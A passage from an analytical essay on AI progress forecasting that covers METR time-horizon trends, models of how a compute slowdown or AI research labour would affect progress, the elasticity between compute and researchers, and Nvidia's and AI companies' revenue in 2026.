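or about 24 months at seven months per doubling. If compute growth halves at the outset, the same 3.4 doublings take about 47 months.

The levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data could make delays much longer. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve that allows for diminishing returns to compute. It matched the data slightly better (an R² of 0.972), and with this curve the slowdown delayed the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. They therefore describe their main results as a lower bound if returns are diminishing. The extra five years come from a slight bend in 30 data points, which shows how sensitive long extrapolations are to the shape of $F$.

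### Time horizons have outrun the baseline

The trend from which the model measures its delays is now out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% success rate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. At seven months per doubling, frontier models would have reached tasks that take a 40-hour working week around the start of 2028.

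The frontier time horizon reached about a working week more than a year early. METR's newest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they show that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The increase from GPT-5's time horizon to a working week implies nearly the same doubling time.

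Forecasters who knew the data well also expected slower progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, above the "somewhat less than 20 hours" implied by the long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, compared with about five hours for a model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

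The individual measurements are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and METR estimated the rest. By May it was warning that the task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, though these will also be hard to time.

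The pace is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found an acceleration too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Two newer models then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin.

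Part of the problem is that the baseline averages over two periods with different growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in METR's time horizons rose by 40% in October 2024, around when AI companies began training AI systems to reason with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. The derivation assumes a constant growth rate, but that rate had probably already changed when the model appeared.

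In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) gives another reason to doubt that equal multiples of time horizon are equal steps. He estimates how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes a person, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through the easier range within the period that Whitfill and colleagues used. Later growth should therefore have been slower than the baseline, which makes the acceleration since then more striking.

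It also counts against the version of the model with strongly diminishing returns to compute. If returns had been diminishing that quickly, horizon growth should have slowed even while compute kept growing at the same rate, unless something else sped up more than enough to compensate.

METR's results don't show that AI can do a week of ordinary office work. METR stresses that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace,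 so dates derived from METR's tasks are probably at least 18 months too early for real research work. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

### Did compute cause the acceleration?

The prediction for a slowdown is still untested, because growth in compute has not yet slowed much at the leading companies. But proportionality should also hold when growth speeds up, so the acceleration in time horizon is a test of it. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, which means that time horizon's exponential growth rate nearly doubled. The growth rate of compute rose much less. Judging by its spending, OpenAI's rose by something like 30% in 2026, and the world's did not rise at all.

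Something besides the quantity of compute must therefore have changed, and reinforcement learning (RL) is one candidate. Companies at first spent little on RL, so they could multiply that spending quickly without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that also puts recent growth at about 10x a year, predicts that growth will slow once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If so, the old link between compute and time horizon would return after a few years of faster growth.

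AI's own contribution to research is the other candidate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the assessors think AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued, though Anthropic redacted the evidence for that.

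In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist prefers the RL explanation for Anthropic too. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024, and that of Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect a second acceleration on top of the first, but each company seems to have had only one. Anthropic could simply have started large-scale RL later.

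How much a chip shortage would slow AI progress depends on which explanation is right. In the version of the model that includes researchers, labour accounts for about two thirds of the input to algorithmic progress. Suppose that compute grows 4x a year and that AI raises the growth of effective research labour from 1.6x to a sustained 10x a year. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by a little over a quarter, instead of nearly half. But Cotra herself treats experiment compute as roughly as important as labour, and faster researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so tenfold growth would be very hard to sustain.

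### Small training runs and fast algorithms

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 statement from Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This seems at first to refute any forecast based on compute. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he knows how much compute its models used. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders have typically guessed too high. Anthropic has clarified that the $10^{26}$ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

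Outside estimates of algorithmic progress have also risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the efficiency gain at about 6x a year, twice the 3x that 80,000 Hours uses. Whitfill and colleagues got about 3.5x from METR's data, but with a confidence interval of about 2x to 37x, which is too wide to rule out most other estimates.

If training compute grows 4x a year, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute when algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and 56% when it improves 6x. If Anthropic's training compute has grown more slowly than 4x a year, the algorithms' share is higher, and it is fair to say they "dominated" the growth.

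But the model is about what causes algorithmic progress. If a company kept its training runs the same size for years while its experiment compute grew fourfold each year, all of its gains in effective compute would come from better algorithms. In the model, all of those gains would still depend on growing compute, and halving the growth of experiment compute would halve the growth of the company's time horizon.

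Anthropic may not be far from that case. A run of $10^{26}$ operations is small compared with the compute a leading company has available. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the largest data centre of June 2025, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, could complete such a run in around ten days. Final training runs can therefore use only a small part of a leading company's annual compute. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, and much of what remains after that goes to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and in one of their calculations they assume training uses a tenth of research compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

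Companies could partly make up for a shortage by moving chips from experiments to training, but the gain would be modest. If training's share of research compute rose from a tenth to a fifth, training compute would double and compute for experiments would fall by about 11%. With the exponents Whitfill and colleagues use, the time horizon would be about 1.3 times as long, which is less than half a doubling.

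Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that algorithmic progress can also depend on compute because many innovations help a lot only in large training runs. In his made-up example, a new design improves efficiency by 1.1x in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and by 4x in one of $10^{25}$. If training runs stopped growing, some of what people count as algorithmic progress would therefore disappear. Davidson suspects that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at the scale they are currently using, but he would like them to publish the data.

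Sixfold yearly progress in algorithms is hard to reconcile with the model's numbers, even if it is consistent with the model's structure. With $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.95, it requires experiment compute to grow about 6.6x a year, which is faster than at OpenAI and much faster than the world's AI compute is growing. Sixfold progress therefore implies that either experiments yield more or labour contributes more than Whitfill and colleagues assume. A larger yield from experiments would keep horizon growth proportional to compute growth, while a larger contribution from labour would weaken the link. The best evidence would come from a company that kept doing research after its experiment compute stopped growing, but no leading company has been in that position recently.

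### The same slowdown with newer figures

So proportionality is probably too strong an assumption, but it gives a usable upper estimate of the delay if returns to compute are not diminishing. The table applies it to a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. In the slowdown columns, compute growth halves at the start of 2028.

| Milestone at 50% success | 3.6-month doubling | With slowdown | 7-month doubling | With slowdown |
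|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Spring 2032 |

ErnestScribbler finds that the true starting horizon could be shorter by a factor of 2.3. If it is, the dates without a slowdown are about four months later at the fast pace and eight months later at the slow one.

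In the original forecast, the slowdown delayed the one-month horizon by four years. It now causes almost no delay, because AI would reach that horizon before or just after the slowdown begins. The delay may also be small at 80% success. METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours for Mythos in the spring of 2026, which at the current pace would grow to a working month around the end of 2027. This assumes that the 80% horizon keeps growing as fast as the 50% horizon. The two have historically moved together, but a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that they have recently diverged.

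The delay in reaching the one-year horizon depends heavily on the starting pace. The same slowdown delays it by about seven months if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and by more than two years if they go back to doubling every seven months. Someone who thinks the gains from RL are about to run out should therefore expect a longer delay from a chip shortage than someone who thinks the current pace will last.

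## Can AI speed up AI research when computing power is scarce?

How long a chip shortage delays AI depends on whether extra research labour can make up for the experiments the shortage prevents. AI systems may soon do the work of thousands of researchers, but they would all share the same limited supply of chips for testing ideas. Progress could speed up even while compute grows slowly if these systems can manage with fewer or smaller experiments, but otherwise most of them will be waiting for results much of the time.

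A software-only singularity is a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips. Its plausibility depends on the same question. The compute-slowdown model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leaves out AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes them and tries to measure how well they could replace compute.

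### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Here it combines experiment compute $E$ and research labour $L$ into research effort $F$:

$$F = \left(aE^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The weight $a$ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = E^{a}L^{1-a}$, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

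Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and research effort becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

times what it was. More labour can only shrink the second term in the denominator towards zero, so effort never gets above 2. With an elasticity of 1 it rises to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, and there is no ceiling.

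| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The maximum research speedup rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. Compute is a bottleneck at elasticities of both 0.5 and 0.8, but research can speed up by at most 2x at 0.5 and by up to 16x at 0.8.

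### When a speed-up feeds itself

Faster research is not yet a singularity. For that, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. Whitfill and Wu use nearly the same equation for algorithmic progress as the compute-slowdown model, with research effort in the place of experiment compute:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}F^{\lambda}$$

They then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so research labour grows along with $A$ even though the number of chips is fixed. Whether growth explodes depends on the elasticity:

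- Below 1, compute caps research effort, and growth explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find as research advances ($\beta < 0$).
- At 1, it explodes if $(1-a)\lambda/\beta > 1$.
- Above 1, it explodes if $\lambda/\beta > 1$.

Whitfill and Wu find the first case fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own. For the other two, the compute-slowdown model's value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ gives a rough idea of how close AI research might be to meeting their conditions. This value is just short of what an elasticity above 1 requires and, with equal weights, only about half of what an elasticity of exactly 1 requires. But nobody knows the ratio precisely, and Whitfill and Wu cite 2024 work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found a value above 1 possible, on mixed evidence. A high elasticity therefore makes a software-only singularity plausible but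 not certain.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies increased their compute per employee by a larger percentage than the relative price changed, compute and staff would be substitutes.

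Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which makes the two strong substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also ran the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. By that measure, experiments had become *more* expensive relative to staff, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

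| Data | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. That seems generous for raw compute, where calculating prices differently lowers the estimate from well above 1 to slightly below 1, the threshold at which the conditions for a singularity change.

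The near-zero estimates are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied it to every company and every year, which assumes, as they acknowledge, that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, where it cancels out, so the regression measures only how headcount moved with relative prices for a given size of training run. These companies were hiring fast throughout the period, probably for reasons mostly unrelated to chip prices, so an estimate near zero isn't surprising.

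The study does more to identify the source of the disagreement than to settle it. If AI research needs a certain amount of computation, labour can probably replace much of it, but probably not if the research needs a certain number of experiments at frontier scale.

### Fewer experiments, or better ones

Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, is one of the main proponents of the view that compute is a strong bottleneck on AI research. On this view, having ideas is the easy part of research, and testing which ones work takes large experiments, however clever the person who proposed them. The argument would be stronger if some algorithms helped only in large training runs, because researchers couldn't discover their value on small models. Past algorithmic progress is consistent with this view, since it happened while companies' compute was growing very fast.

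The opposing argument is that good researchers get more out of each experiment. According to Whitfill and Wu, such researchers can design tests more carefully, discard weak ideas before running anything, and learn from small models. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over reliably, the compute for one frontier run is enough for a thousand tests. But human researchers already do this, and a fixed reduction in the compute per test doesn't change the conditions for a singularity. To change them, AI would have to become better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, and keep improving.

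Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the bottleneck has been weak so far. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The elasticity governs the second link. Davidson argues that extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress without faster growth in compute, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse.

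He accepts that compute may still limit AI research. He has always found the most plausible bottleneck views to be those in which this happens somewhat later, and the new evidence doesn't rule them out. The evidence changed his view of the second link only a little, but it changed his view of the first much more, because AI turned out to be better at research than he had realised. He leaves open whether a runaway will happen, but he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without one. Much of his disagreement with Erdil is therefore about how far a speed-up can go before compute stops it.

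### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Davidson's evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

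Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the most detailed account of METR's numbers. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has probably about doubled in pace, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

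The result depends on the method, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks giving estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The acceleration is also hard to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend, while the unreleased models show continuing acceleration.

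METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and thinks factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with large-scale reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI labour then sustaining it. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

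Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. A doubling also matters for safety policy because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

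Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to the elasticity. METR did say it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading the assessment. It does seem to deserve considerable weight, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

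### Eight times the code

A twofold speed-up is small compared with the growth in Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates how much of the increase could translate into faster research.

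The first thing in the way is everything researchers do apart from coding, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. Suppose coding used to take half their time. If research needed coding and other work in strictly fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output. Kwa's simplest model is less strict and has an elasticity of 1 between the two kinds of work. (This is a different elasticity from the one between labour and compute.) Researchers' output then rises by

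$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimated rise in researchers' output barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers reallocated their time. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers shift most of their time to other work. AI must then make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time this frees raises their output 2.75-fold. If the two are close substitutes, with an elasticity of 3, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to make it only 4.2 times as fast, and their output rises about 3.1-fold.

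The quality of the code matters more. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also write longer programs to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 lowers the gain to about 2x. Some of the new code is also barely useful, since people now write programs that weren't worth the effort by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

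Experiment compute then limits what the extra labour achieves. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

$$\text{research speed-up} = (\text{labour speed-up})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute increase})^{0.45}$$

This is the CES function with an elasticity of 1. If compute stays the same, a labour gain of 2.8x speeds up research by about 1.8x, and doubling the pace takes a labour gain of 3.5x. An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up research less than twofold, even before discounting for the code's quality.

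Staff surveys give higher figures, but they are poor evidence. Anthropic's employees reported a median gain of 4x in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, and considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. People are also bad at judging their own speed with AI. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

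### What agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer days than people did. But an agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

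A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

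Anthropic also collects data on how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. People were therefore still leading most of the work in late 2026.

These success rates describe how much labour AI can supply, and they are only indirect evidence about the elasticity. An agent that finishes every task would still have to wait for experiments. The tasks that agents fail at also matter, because they take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents do more of the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this human bottleneck separately. In its equations, better technology produces more AI research from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only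 people can do. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can show when a shortage of human labour stops holding up research, but not when a shortage of chips stops doing so.

OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown significantly. The record therefore may not show that AI labour helps companies run more tests.

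### Too little extra labour to tell

If most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI labour, the elasticity can't be close to zero. If it were zero, extra labour wouldn't have sped up progress, because Anthropic's compute wasn't growing any faster than before. So Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate looks wrong, at least for the amounts of labour companies have now.

The evidence gives little indication of how far above zero the elasticity is. With equal weights and fixed compute, a 2.5x gain in labour raises research effort by 1.4x at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.6x at 1, and 1.7x at 2. METR's plausible range for the acceleration, 1.3x to 3x, includes all three results. The differences become large only when labour has grown tenfold or more.

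Extra researchers speed up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute. If algorithms account for half of all progress, a 1.7x overall speed-up from AI therefore requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast. This also favours a higher elasticity, because an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights caps the algorithmic speed-up at 2x. However, a 2.5x labour gain couldn't produce a 2.4x speed-up at any elasticity. Either labour had grown well beyond Kwa's estimate by October, or algorithms account for much more than half of Anthropic's progress, as Kaplan's statement suggests, or AI deserves less of the credit than METR gives it. All three could be partly true.

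A clearer test may come in 2027. If AI labour keeps growing and progress reaches three or four times its old pace while compute grows at its usual rate, an elasticity around 0.5 would be very hard to defend. If progress levels off near twice its old pace while agents keep improving at research tasks, compute would be the most likely cause.

### What a shortage would do to automated research

None of this evidence comes from a period of scarce compute. Kwa estimates that compute has been tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research input about 1.6x a year even with no extra labour. Forecasters also need to know what happens when compute grows more slowly, which Anthropic's experience of unusually fast labour growth doesn't show.

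The CES function, again with equal weights, gives a rough idea of how much research effort a company loses if its experiment compute halves. The table shows the results.

| Elasticity | Loss with today's labour | Loss with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |

At today's level of labour, the company loses about 30% at each elasticity. After a tenfold increase in labour, the loss is more than three times as large at an elasticity of 0.5 as at 2. If labour and compute are complements, automating research makes AI progress more vulnerable to a chip shortage, because idle researchers can't replace the missing experiments.

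AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this inference compute as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside experiment compute, training compute and human labour. Once AI does nearly all the research, a shortage that halves a company's chips halves both its experiments and its AI workforce. Research effort then also halves, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two, because halving both inputs to a CES function halves its output. Better algorithms could recover some of this loss by letting each chip run more AI researchers, but that adds only labour, so the gain depends on the elasticity.

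## Does slow adoption delay AI capabilities or only their economic effects?

Slow adoption could delay new AI capabilities as well as their economic effects, because automated research needs chips and AI companies increasingly pay for chips with money from customers.

So far, slow adoption seems to have delayed AI's economic effects much more than its capabilities. Most businesses still make little use of AI, but a minority of heavy users and many investors have kept funding for chips growing.

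### A forecast from Nvidia's sales

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses revenue to forecast when AI will automate all remote work. Erdil thinks people who expect this within a few years are extrapolating a vague sense of how impressive AI has become, without knowing how impressive it needs to be. No benchmark measures the ability to do remote jobs, but revenue at least reflects what people will pay for. Nvidia's revenue is convenient because the company publishes it every quarter and sells AI chips to AI companies, big technology firms and others.

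Erdil's threshold is the worldwide wage bill for work that can be done remotely. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so scaling up gives a world total of roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

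In late 2024 Nvidia's annualised revenue was about $140 billion, a little over seven doublings short of the threshold. If growth stayed exponential, revenue would reach the threshold in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. Erdil prefers a projection between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

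The wait depends heavily on how much growth slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that each later one takes proportionately longer.

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 years |

Erdil writes that allowing for any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. That looks too strong, since slowing growth by 10% with each doubling adds only three years. His argument depends on a large slowdown, which he expects mainly because of what happened after the dotcom boom. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average between 1990 and 2000, but has doubled at most twice since then, after adjusting for inflation.

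The $20 trillion threshold matters just as much. Reaching it would show when AI has large economic effects more than when it becomes capable, because employers would already be paying for AI on that scale. The threshold is also based on AI labour costing about as much as the human labour it replaces. If AI did every remote job for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and sales would reach it in about seven years even with growth falling 30% per doubling.

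Erdil has reason to expect AI labour to be expensive at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the research tasks OpenAI's Deep Research agent performs. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on jobs that human brains are better suited to. In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, roughly the same as world output per person. Revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT was released.

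### Nvidia's sales against the forecast

If annualised revenue grows by $20 billion each quarter, quarterly revenue grows by $5 billion. NVIDIA's revenue was $35.08 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024, according to AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*. Erdil's straight line reaches about $75 billion eight quarters later. NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which is 54% above that line.

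Doubling every year would have brought quarterly revenue to $140 billion. The in-between path, again with a one-year first doubling, gives about $115 billion, which almost exactly matches the actual figure. The match is probably a coincidence, because growth slows on that path, while Nvidia's growth sped up. Sales rose 62% in the year to October 2025 (NVIDIA 2025) and 103% in the year after that. In the latest quarter they rose by $19.6 billion, nearly four times the increase on Erdil's straight line.

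Restarting the calculation from late 2026 gives earlier dates for the slowing path. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling of chip sales from then on, sales reach $20 trillion around 2040. If sales instead keep growing 103% a year, they reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about the same date as on Erdil's original exponential path. Chip spending would then equal about a fifth of today's world output, so the exponential path is hard to believe unless AI first makes the economy much bigger.

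Nvidia's sales are also poor evidence about adoption. Large cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those companies buy chips in the hope of renting them out or using them to build products, so if customer demand falls short, Nvidia's revenue will reflect it only after a delay. The AI companies' own sales are a more direct test of adoption.

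### What AI companies earn and lose

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Multiple of revenue a year earlier | 12.3 | About 2.6 |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

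Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth fell to 47% in the latest quarter from 144% the quarter before. Price cuts and contract discounts took away about $600 million. But 47% a quarter is still more than a fourfold increase per year, so this isn't yet the kind of slowdown Erdil's argument depends on. OpenAI's growth picked up after a slower period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. However, Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

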